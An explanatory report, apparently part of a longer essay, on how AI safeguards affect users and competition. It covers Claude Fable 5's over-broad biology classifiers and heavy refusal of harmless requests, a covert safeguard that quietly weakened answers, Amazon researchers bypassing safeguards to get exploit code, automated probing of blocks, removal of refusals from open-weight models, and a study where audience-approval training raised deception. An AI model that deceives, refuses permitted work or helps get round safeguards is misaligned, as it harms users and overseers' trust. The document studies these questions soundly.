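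The biology classifier was the broadest. Anthropic believed the unconstrained model could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, and the company couldn't yet reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers benefited from getting Fable sooner, but biologists gained little.

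### How often the classifiers triggered

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request was probably much lower. If every session had 20 requests, each equally likely to trigger a fallback, a 5 percent session rate would mean about one fallback per 400 requests. At that rate, a user who opened ten sessions in a week would still have a 40 percent chance of at least one fallback.

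Fallbacks were not spread evenly, however, so averages understate how much they affected some users. Anthropic's only published estimate by traffic rather than by session was for a separate safeguard on AI development, which it expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would affect at least 30 percent of their traffic.

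Independent testers found rates much higher than 5 percent because their tests involve more science and security than ordinary use does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected their results.

| Test | Share of tasks that triggered a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long computer tasks) | about 35% |
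| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Vals AI also measured the fallback's effect on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93 percent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, but scored 56 percent and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Opus had therefore supplied correct answers to about 38 percent of the questions, which a developer who had not set up a fallback would not have received.

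### False positives by design

Some of Fable's false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. The margin was much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

beSpacific's *Anthropic's Ambitious Claims Versus Reality* relays reports from The Verge that Fable often passed even "What are mitochondria?" to Opus. *Claude Fable 5 Review*, a software vendor's blog post, lists complaints from programmers about blocks on medical imaging, laboratory automation and music firmware. One of them repeated a blocked request in a new session and got an answer. That could happen because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including earlier messages, files and search results. These anecdotes can't show how common such errors were,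 but the biology cases fit Anthropic's own account of what it was blocking. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

A false positive can also cost the user money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company charges for certain biology, distillation and AI development requests even when it blocks them before Fable has written anything. Anthropic says false positives are rarest in these areas. The charge is meant to deter people from repeatedly testing the safeguards to find a way past them, but it also applies to a student whose harmless biology question is blocked by mistake.

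### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic left one safeguard out of its launch announcement but disclosed it in the original system card. Fable would give weaker help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips. Anthropic could weaken the help by rewriting the request, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small part of its parameters. Users would not be notified, and the answers would still look like the best Fable could give.

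Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It feared that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous models without similar safeguards. It also wanted a technical barrier because its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but some developers would ignore the ban.

Researchers found the passage within hours, and Goldman reported a wide backlash. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies had exaggerated safety risks to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the gap between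 Anthropic and everyone else grew.

Howard's objection is strong if the aim was to slow AI development as a whole. It is weaker against Anthropic's narrower concern about developers with poor safeguards. But that concern justifies the policy only if Anthropic is more careful than the rivals it holds back, and Anthropic made that judgment itself. The safety argument also served Anthropic's commercial interests, as SawStop's did when it campaigned to make saw brakes compulsory. The argument could still be right, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want outside scrutiny.

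Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch. It apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, but it kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also began defending the restriction on national security grounds, arguing that foreign adversaries might use Claude to get more out of their own chips.

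### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An attacker who sees each block can reword the request until one version gets through. The UK AI Security Institute had published a method that automates this, using each block or pass to improve the next attempt. If the only sign of a block is a slightly worse answer, the attacker gets much less information. A hidden safeguard can therefore cover fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

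Concealing a safeguard also keeps users from switching to a rival, because a user who doesn't know her answer was weakened has no reason to take the task elsewhere. But Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though not each use of it, so anyone doing related work had to wonder about every disappointing answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, reports that its author and friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether the safeguard covered their own work. They were "extremely hesitant" to use Fable at all, so a safeguard meant for 0.03 percent of traffic also discouraged work it permitted.

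In the first section's inequality, hiding the safeguard lowers f, the share of uses it blocks, but raises d, the harm from a block. A researcher who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it. The essay adds that users can't report false positives they never see, so Anthropic would lose both the information it needs to fix them and some of the pressure to do so. It also asks why Anthropic left its cybersecurity safeguards visible, if hidden ones resist attack better. One good reason is that if a hidden safeguard misfired on a defender, Fable might lead her to believe that flawed software was safe.

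### The government order

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable went on sale. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

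Anthropic said that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but if it was right, blocking that request protects very few people, because an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It conceded that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This affected programmers, who had lost least from the original safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another article in The Batch, reports that within days some users complained about tighter limits on coding and blocks on basic biology questions.

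### The August repair

In early August Anthropic updated the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for which requests to block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and could help doctors with more clinical tasks.

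Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design were still largely blocked, and the newer Claude Opus 5 answered them instead. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Safeguards in these fields are hard to relax because legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A better classifier can learn to recognize a harmless question about mitochondria, but no classifier can determine from a request to grow a virus whether the person asking works for a vaccine maker.

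### Verified access

Verified access addresses this problem by checking the person as well as the request. Users who prove who they are and what they do get looser safeguards. Anthropic has announced several such programs.

| Program | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards |
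| Biology trusted access, announced in June | A small number of researchers from life science organizations | Fable's underlying model without the biology and chemistry safeguards |
| Cyber Verification Program | Applicants with a legitimate defensive purpose | Looser cybersecurity safeguards on Opus |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

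The engineer who tests his employer's network could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but he would get a more permissive Opus, not the stronger model. To get Mythos, he would need to work for one of the selected partners. On its help page for Fable, Anthropic tells security users to expect high fallback rates even though the model can handle routine security work. Anthropic adds only that it plans to consider wider access for cyberdefense and biology research, with eligibility rules to follow.

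Some critics objected to any company deciding who qualifies. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. He was responding to the hidden safeguard, but selective access raises the same concern. A university laboratory waiting for approval may fall behind a drug company that already has it. Wider access would reduce this unfairness, but it would also give a malicious state more chances to get one of its agents approved.

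### Did users leave?

Anthropic's revenue shows no sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. Fortune (2026) put it at an annual rate of $47 billion in May, before Fable's launch. The company expected $10.9 billion for the second quarter, more than double the first, according to a separate Fortune report (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted from the company's filing for its stock market listing that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he thought it was probably picking up again.

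The slowdown in the third quarter, Fable's first full quarter on the market, has several possible causes besides the safeguards. Some customers who had to find a substitute during the June shutdown may not have come back. From mid-July most subscribers had to pay extra for Fable, and OpenAI widely released its GPT-5.6 models the same month. Revenue had also just doubled in three months, so growth would probably have slowed anyway.

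Total revenue also doesn't show how many customers moved from Fable to another Anthropic model. *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch, reports that the next-best model on the Artificial Analysis index at launch was Opus 4.8, only four points behind. Opus 4.8 cost half as much. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 then addressed many of the complaints about Fable, including the frequent fallbacks, the price and a rule that Anthropic keep all customer data for 30 days. Users annoyed by Fable's safeguards could therefore switch models without leaving Anthropic.

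The data rule was also a safeguard, which Anthropic introduced to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic would have kept copies of the foundation's secret questions under this rule. A bank or law firm with confidential files might hesitate to use Fable for the same reason, even if the classifiers never blocked its requests.

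The August update offers a better test than total revenue because it removed most biology fallbacks and changed little for other users. If people who often ask about biology then increased their use of Fable more than accountants did, for example, the difference would indicate how much the old classifier had reduced use. Economists used similar reasoning when they compared states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Anthropic has the usage records to make this comparison, although it can't see which requests its users took to other companies.

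### What the capability lead protected

Fable's lead was uneven. It came first on most of Vals AI's tests but trailed GPT-5.5 on Agents' Last Exam. There it passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled without a fallback, compared with 23.8 percent for GPT-5.5, and 22.0 percent to GPT-5.5's 24.0 percent when the fallback tasks were included. Some experienced users still judged Fable's lead large enough to outweigh the nuisance of its safeguards. The software engineer Osmani called the guardrails "real friction" but considered Fable the best tool he had for the hard problems it suited. Willison used Fable to plan a small program and then had GPT-5.5 write the code. The safeguards didn't force him to switch, but his example shows how easily a programmer can divide a job between two companies' models.

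Anthropic was still ahead five months later. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found the two roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index but put Fable 17 points ahead on tasks from Epoch staff's own work. These results measure quality, not usage. They show that strict safeguards did not stop Anthropic from offering the strongest public model, and that anyone who left for a rival over the safeguards probably gave up some quality on permitted work.

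Fable's capability lead mainly kept the users whom the safeguards hardly affected. A programmer who has a request passed to Opus 5 once a month has good reason to stay with the better model. In the first section's example with the stronger rival, a user who must choose one product leaves when the constraint blocks more than 7 percent of her uses, and the typical Fable user was probably well below that. The lead does much less for a virologist, because Fable passes much of her work to Opus 5, so she has to compare Opus 5, not Fable, with what other companies offer.

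The safety benefit of the safeguards also depends on Fable's lead. As long as no other available model matches its underlying skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, blocking those uses denies an attacker something he can't get elsewhere. Once a rival offers the same skill with looser safeguards, both the attacker and the engineer can switch. Anthropic would then lose more customers for a smaller gain in safety.

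## Mainstream chatbots and their permissive rivals

Claude Fable 5's lead over its rivals gave users a reason to put up with strict safeguards. The best-known everyday chatbots are closer in quality, and many people already use several, so looser rules might be enough to win customers. Users clearly dislike refusals, but there is little evidence that permissive chatbots have drawn many people away from stricter ones, except perhaps in companion and erotic chat.

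### How refusals do in blind votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed AI models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these votes. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or decency, from technical ones, which cite something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price. Other answers attempted the task but included an ethical or technical disclaimer.

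| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Voters evidently don't mind an ethical warning if an answer follows. When the other model answered normally, an ethical refusal won only 4 percent of the time, while a technical refusal won 13 percent. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment of the person asking. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed their question.

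Ethical refusals were also rare. A model that refused at the average rate would lose only about 0.7 percentage points from its overall win rate, assuming that, had it answered those prompts, it would have won as often as usual.

The votes measure only how much the person asking valued the answer. A refusal gets no credit for protecting a stranger, and a would-be poisoner's vote counts as much as an engineer's. A company that tuned its chatbot to win these votes would therefore have a reason to cut back even its most valuable refusals.

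### What users do after a refusal

A user who votes against a refusal may still keep using the chatbot. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of real conversations to see whether users stopped after a refusal. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Comparing such cases separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request.

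Kireyev had precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of logs. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Ignoring what users had asked would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the answer. With Koala-13b, users who were refused were 21 points less likely to continue than other users, but adjusting for their requests reduced the gap to 3 points.

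The effect also depended on the users. A refusal by OpenAI's GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with many risky requests. In a similar sample for the older GPT-3.5, 78 percent of the written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the request, so users who keep typing may be trying to get past the safeguard. Those who stop may have opened another chatbot, given up on the task, or left for an unrelated reason. The logs come from research-linked websites popular with enthusiasts, and Kireyev did not measure whether anyone closed an account.

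Better wording can make a refusal less annoying without making it less safe. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), giving general information without the dangerous details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Another experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), found that explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. Users still preferred false answers to refusals, which is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of quality. But seeing refusals did not significantly change how they rated the chatbot's other answers, which is consistent with splitting.

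### Grok and the demand for fewer rules

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, recruited mainly through technology forums. In the 170 answers about what frustrated users most, the most common complaint was made-up facts (22.4 percent), followed by content filtering (15.3 percent). Complaints about filtering were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude, yet those two had among the highest average satisfaction scores, at 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5.

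Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, attracted the users who cared most about permissiveness. They rated its content policy 3.69 out of 5 in importance, higher than any other reason for choosing it. But their average satisfaction was only 3.50. Only 26 people rated Grok, so the low score could be due to chance, but there is no sign that looser rules made up for its other weaknesses. Even Grok's users cared less about permissiveness than ChatGPT's users cared about its interface, which they rated 4.06 in importance.

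### Does safety require false positives?

If a chatbot could block dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones, permissive rivals would have less to offer legitimate users. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested how often 21 open-weight models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. Their main test used 80,359 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. An AI judge classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows five of the models.

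| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe answers (r = −0.032). This result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that models that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer unsafe answers. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore go too far when they conclude that one can learn essentially nothing about a model's vulnerability to harmful requests from its refusal rate.

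The Qwen models made very few errors of either kind, so they are better evidence that a safe model need not produce many false positives. Making a model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones can reduce both kinds of error. But at any given level of skill, a developer who wants to catch more dangerous requests has to accept more false positives, as Anthropic did with Fable. Differences in skill raise the correlation and differences in strictness lower it, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean that developers face no tradeoff.

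The test requests also leave out the hardest cases, where the danger depends on who is asking, as with the engineer's request for attack code. A test that labels every request as either harmless or harmful can't represent these cases. Most of the false positives in the audit are errors that a better model could learn to avoid, like an older Llama model's refusal to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

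The audit tested models only in English and included no commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Harm was also difficult to measure, as two AI judges agreed closely on which answers were refusals but much less on which were unsafe. On a test of hateful language, one judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 0.11 percent of harmful requests as unsafe, and the other rated ten times as many unsafe.

### Replika and Character.AI

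Replika is an app in which each user talks to a single AI companion, often for months. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, the companions stopped taking part in erotic role-play, which many users had paid for. Users described grief and anger. In late March, Luka restored the old behavior only for people who had joined before February 1.

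Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the app had about 250,000 paying subscribers that March. Without a January figure for comparison, we can't tell how many had left. Some users moved to smaller, more permissive apps, including Soulmate, which closed later that year.

A companion is harder to replace than a chatbot that writes code. In the first section's inequality, a user who is attached to a companion has a large loss from the blocked use, d, but also a large switching cost, k, because the companion's memories and personality stay behind. Splitting use between two apps is also less appealing, since a new companion is a poor substitute for a familiar one. Many unhappy users may therefore have stayed and complained. Luka's compromise let people who already depended on the feature use it, while preventing new users from coming to depend on it.

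Character.AI is an app where people chat with characters that other users have created. In October 2025, facing lawsuits from families who blamed it for harm to their children, including suicides, the company said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. It offered them interactive stories instead. The company said that fewer than 10 percent of its about 20 million monthly users were minors, though some children probably gave a false age.

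Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that earlier safety changes had already driven away much of the company's teenage audience, and he expected more to leave. Losing those users may have worried the company less than further lawsuits. But whether the ban protected the teenagers depends on where they went, which the company's user numbers don't record. When British pornography sites introduced age checks, some children moved to sites without them. Some of Character.AI's teenagers could likewise have moved to other companion apps.

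### OpenAI's adult mode and Grok's images

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted ChatGPT to "treat adult users like adults" and to allow erotica for those who verified their age, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

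Critics of OpenAI's plan for a sexual chatbot feared it would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

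The feature never launched, so there are no sales to compare. The investors' objections are still informative because investors usually welcome new revenue. TechSpot connects their worries to Grok and notes that OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides. OpenAI was also turning toward products for businesses. A business that offers its customers a chatbot may prefer a supplier without a reputation for erotica, much as a travel agency would pay for a model that doesn't give legal advice.

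Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to digitally undress real people in photographs, including children, and flooded the social network X with the results. Indonesia and Malaysia were among the countries that temporarily blocked Grok. xAI also faced threats of legal action and had to restrict the tool.

The large number of images showed that many people wanted to use Grok this way, but not that xAI gained lasting customers. Grok was built into X, so people with an X account could try it without switching services. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, taken shortly before the scandal, 15 percent of respondents had used Grok in the previous six months, and 78 percent of those who reported their plan used the free version. No comparable survey covers the period after the restrictions, so it is unclear how many users left or what they used instead.

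The people in the photographs suffered most of the harm, and they had no say in which chatbot someone else used. But regulators and courts can make the company behind the chatbot pay for some of that harm. A permissive company may gain users who want content that its rivals block and still lose money if it loses access to whole countries.

### Training a model to win an audience

Competition can also make a chatbot less honest without changing what it refuses. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements or posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people, who each chose the version they preferred, and the researchers retrained the model on the winning versions. In the version of the experiment shown below,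 the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
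| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as a 189 percent rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, but most of the absolute increases were small. Llama's posts became more accurate.

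The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. In a test that supports part of the simulation, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. But they only chose between descriptions, whereas a real customer who receives the wrong watch case can return it and buy from someone else next time.

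The experiment therefore gives some evidence that training a model on immediate approval can reward exaggeration. It did not test refusals, but ethical refusals rarely win Chatbot Arena votes, which suggests that the same kind of training would discourage them.

### Permissiveness against price, quality and habit

Price probably matters more than permissiveness to most paying users. Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor, 22 percent would move to a cheaper plan and 15 percent would stop using AI tools. People often exaggerate such intentions, and the survey did not ask about stricter filters. Still, more than half said they would leave or downgrade after a moderate price rise, while only 15 percent of the complaints concerned filtering.

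People also seem to stay with a product out of habit. Of the ChatGPT users surveyed, 72 percent had started with it, and they rated it 4.16 out of 5. Those who had tried another chatbot first rated it 2.82. Familiarity may explain part of that gap, but people who had tried other chatbots may also be harder to please.

Answer quality helps explain why companies with strict chatbots keep most of their customers. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used blind votes to estimate how people choose between models when some may refuse. Proprietary models refused more often than open-weight ones but had larger market shares because their answers were better. Their refusals let weaker open-weight models compete for risky requests, which would otherwise have gone to the proprietary models.

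Customers can thus use a permissive rival for the tasks a stricter chatbot blocks and keep the stricter one for everything else. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82 percent of active users had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months, so many could split their work this way without signing up for anything new. Someone who mainly wants erotica has much less reason to keep the stricter chatbot, because it blocks most of what they want.

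Kireyev and Vitorino also estimate that applying the same moderation rules to every model could further concentrate the market in favor of proprietary models. If every model refused the same requests, users would have no reason to choose a weaker one for its permissiveness. The rules would have to cover open-weight models too, but anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

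## Open-weight models with the safeguards removed

Switching from one hosted chatbot to another exchanges one company's rules for another's, but a person who runs an open-weight model on her own computer can escape such rules altogether. The developer of a hosted chatbot can screen requests, ban accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once, because every request passes through its servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which anyone with the weights can often remove cheaply and without much expertise.

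In 1974, every driver who disliked the seat belt interlock had to unplug his own. With AI, one person can remove a model's refusals and post the modified model for everyone else to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), release is irreversible. Websites can delete a modified model, which deters many casual misusers, but copies already downloaded still work.

### How many modified models there are

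In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the main website for sharing AI models for terms such as "uncensored". By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (online folders that usually hold one model each). Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied at least partly with 19.2 percent of the requests, and the modified models with 80.0 percent. One unmodified model complied with 39 percent, and the other four averaged about 14 percent.

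An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores almost always matched Sokhansanj's own reading of 300 of them. A bigger limitation is that the 20 models were not a random sample, because the selection favored large and recent ones. The search terms also included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models whose refusals nobody had tried to remove. The test measured whether a model would answer but didn't check whether the answer was correct, and a modified model might give a would-be poisoner instructions that don't work.

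10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts original modified models separately from compressed copies, which need less memory. The company collected 17,727 search results from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them, without human checks. The classifier identified 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. It rejected 30 percent of the results as false matches, which suggests that a count based mainly on search terms can be much too high. Lin, Li and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a broader search and collected 17,104 candidates. Estimates of the supply therefore range from about 3,500 to 17,000, depending on whether they count originals, copies or everything a search finds.

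The supply of modified models grew quickly once removing refusals took less skill. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. But developers had already begun building many more applications on modified models in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that applications depend more on ease of installation than on the number of models, which makes sense because a developer needs only one model that works.

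### Why downloads are not users

The repositories that Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million downloads, though counts were missing for about a tenth of them. A single ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million. Modified models thus made up a small share of open-weight downloads, but download counts don't show how many people used a model. The website doesn't publish downloads per person, and someone who rents a new server for each session may download the same model dozens of times, while one download can supply an application with thousands of users.

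The number of repositories is an even poorer measure of use. Twenty accounts received 86 percent of the downloads, so hundreds of others had very small audiences. Many repositories also hold the same model in different formats. A fourfold rise in new models could mean four times as many users, or the same enthusiasts trying out a new tool.

### What developers build with them

10a Labs also searched a large code-sharing website and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a modified model. General chatbots made up 37 percent, cybersecurity and document-processing tools 16 percent each, and sexual role-play and storytelling about 6 percent. The classifier labeled 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It labeled the rest ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate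 and harmful purposes.

The study put no application in a harmless category, so "ambiguous" covers everything from a tool for summarizing documents to one for testing a network's defenses. The malicious category is also broad, because it includes applications for content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Most of the applications probably have few users, since they averaged only seven stars (the website's equivalent of bookmarks) each, or about 11,600 in total. But a criminal who writes a tool for his own use has no reason to publish it, so the search would miss the applications that matter most.

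### Why people choose them

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 134 widely discussed posts, with comments, from a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025. Some members resented refusals and compared a chatbot with strict filters to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted modified models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. Members also valued privacy, control and low running costs. One used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information private. Another complained that a company's unannounced update had broken his workflow. The study doesn't show how common each motive was, and forum members are more enthusiastic about local models than most people.

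These motives lead to different products. Someone who wants privacy or control can run an ordinary open-weight model at home, and someone who wants a low price can use one through a hosting company. Only people who want fewer refusals have a reason to seek out a modified model. Loosening a closed chatbot's rules might win some of them back, but it wouldn't help the therapist.

Usage data suggest that most demand for open-weight models is for unmodified ones. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 on a major service that offers many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), which analyzed 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of traffic on the same service, found that role-play was the most common use of open models, followed by programming. It suggests that people choose open models for role-play because these models can be uncensored or are easier to customize.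 Since almost all the models on the service were unmodified, many users evidently found them permissive enough.

Cost gives businesses a strong motive to switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. It also quotes a developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek, a Chinese one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single company hosting open models was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That traffic doesn't show that users are rejecting safeguards, because a firm that switches to save money would do so even if neither model ever refused a request.

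### The cost of switching in late 2026

A small model costs little to run. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about eight billion parameters. A model that size takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range graphics card, and compressed versions can run on a phone. Many people already own suitable hardware and would pay only for electricity, though installation takes some time. Before early 2025, forum members described a steep learning curve, but installation has since become easier. Some developers also offer modified models as bots in a messaging app, so users don't have to install a model.

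The best open models are far larger than the typical modified model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). That is 350 times as many as the typical modified model has. Even at half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes. Laptops due in autumn 2026 would have up to 128 gigabytes of memory and run models of about 120 billion parameters, according to *Kimi K3领衔开源突围* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese digest of an Atlantic Council article. Kimi K3 would need the memory of eleven such laptops, so nearly everyone who wants to use a model of that size has to rent servers or rely on a hosting company. A host can impose its own rules, and renting a server requires more skill than installing a small model.

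A user who switches to an open-weight model also gives up some quality. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the lag from scores on a broad index of AI tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for general and cybersecurity skills.

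| Date of estimate | Skills tested | Source | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General | Raschka | 93 days |

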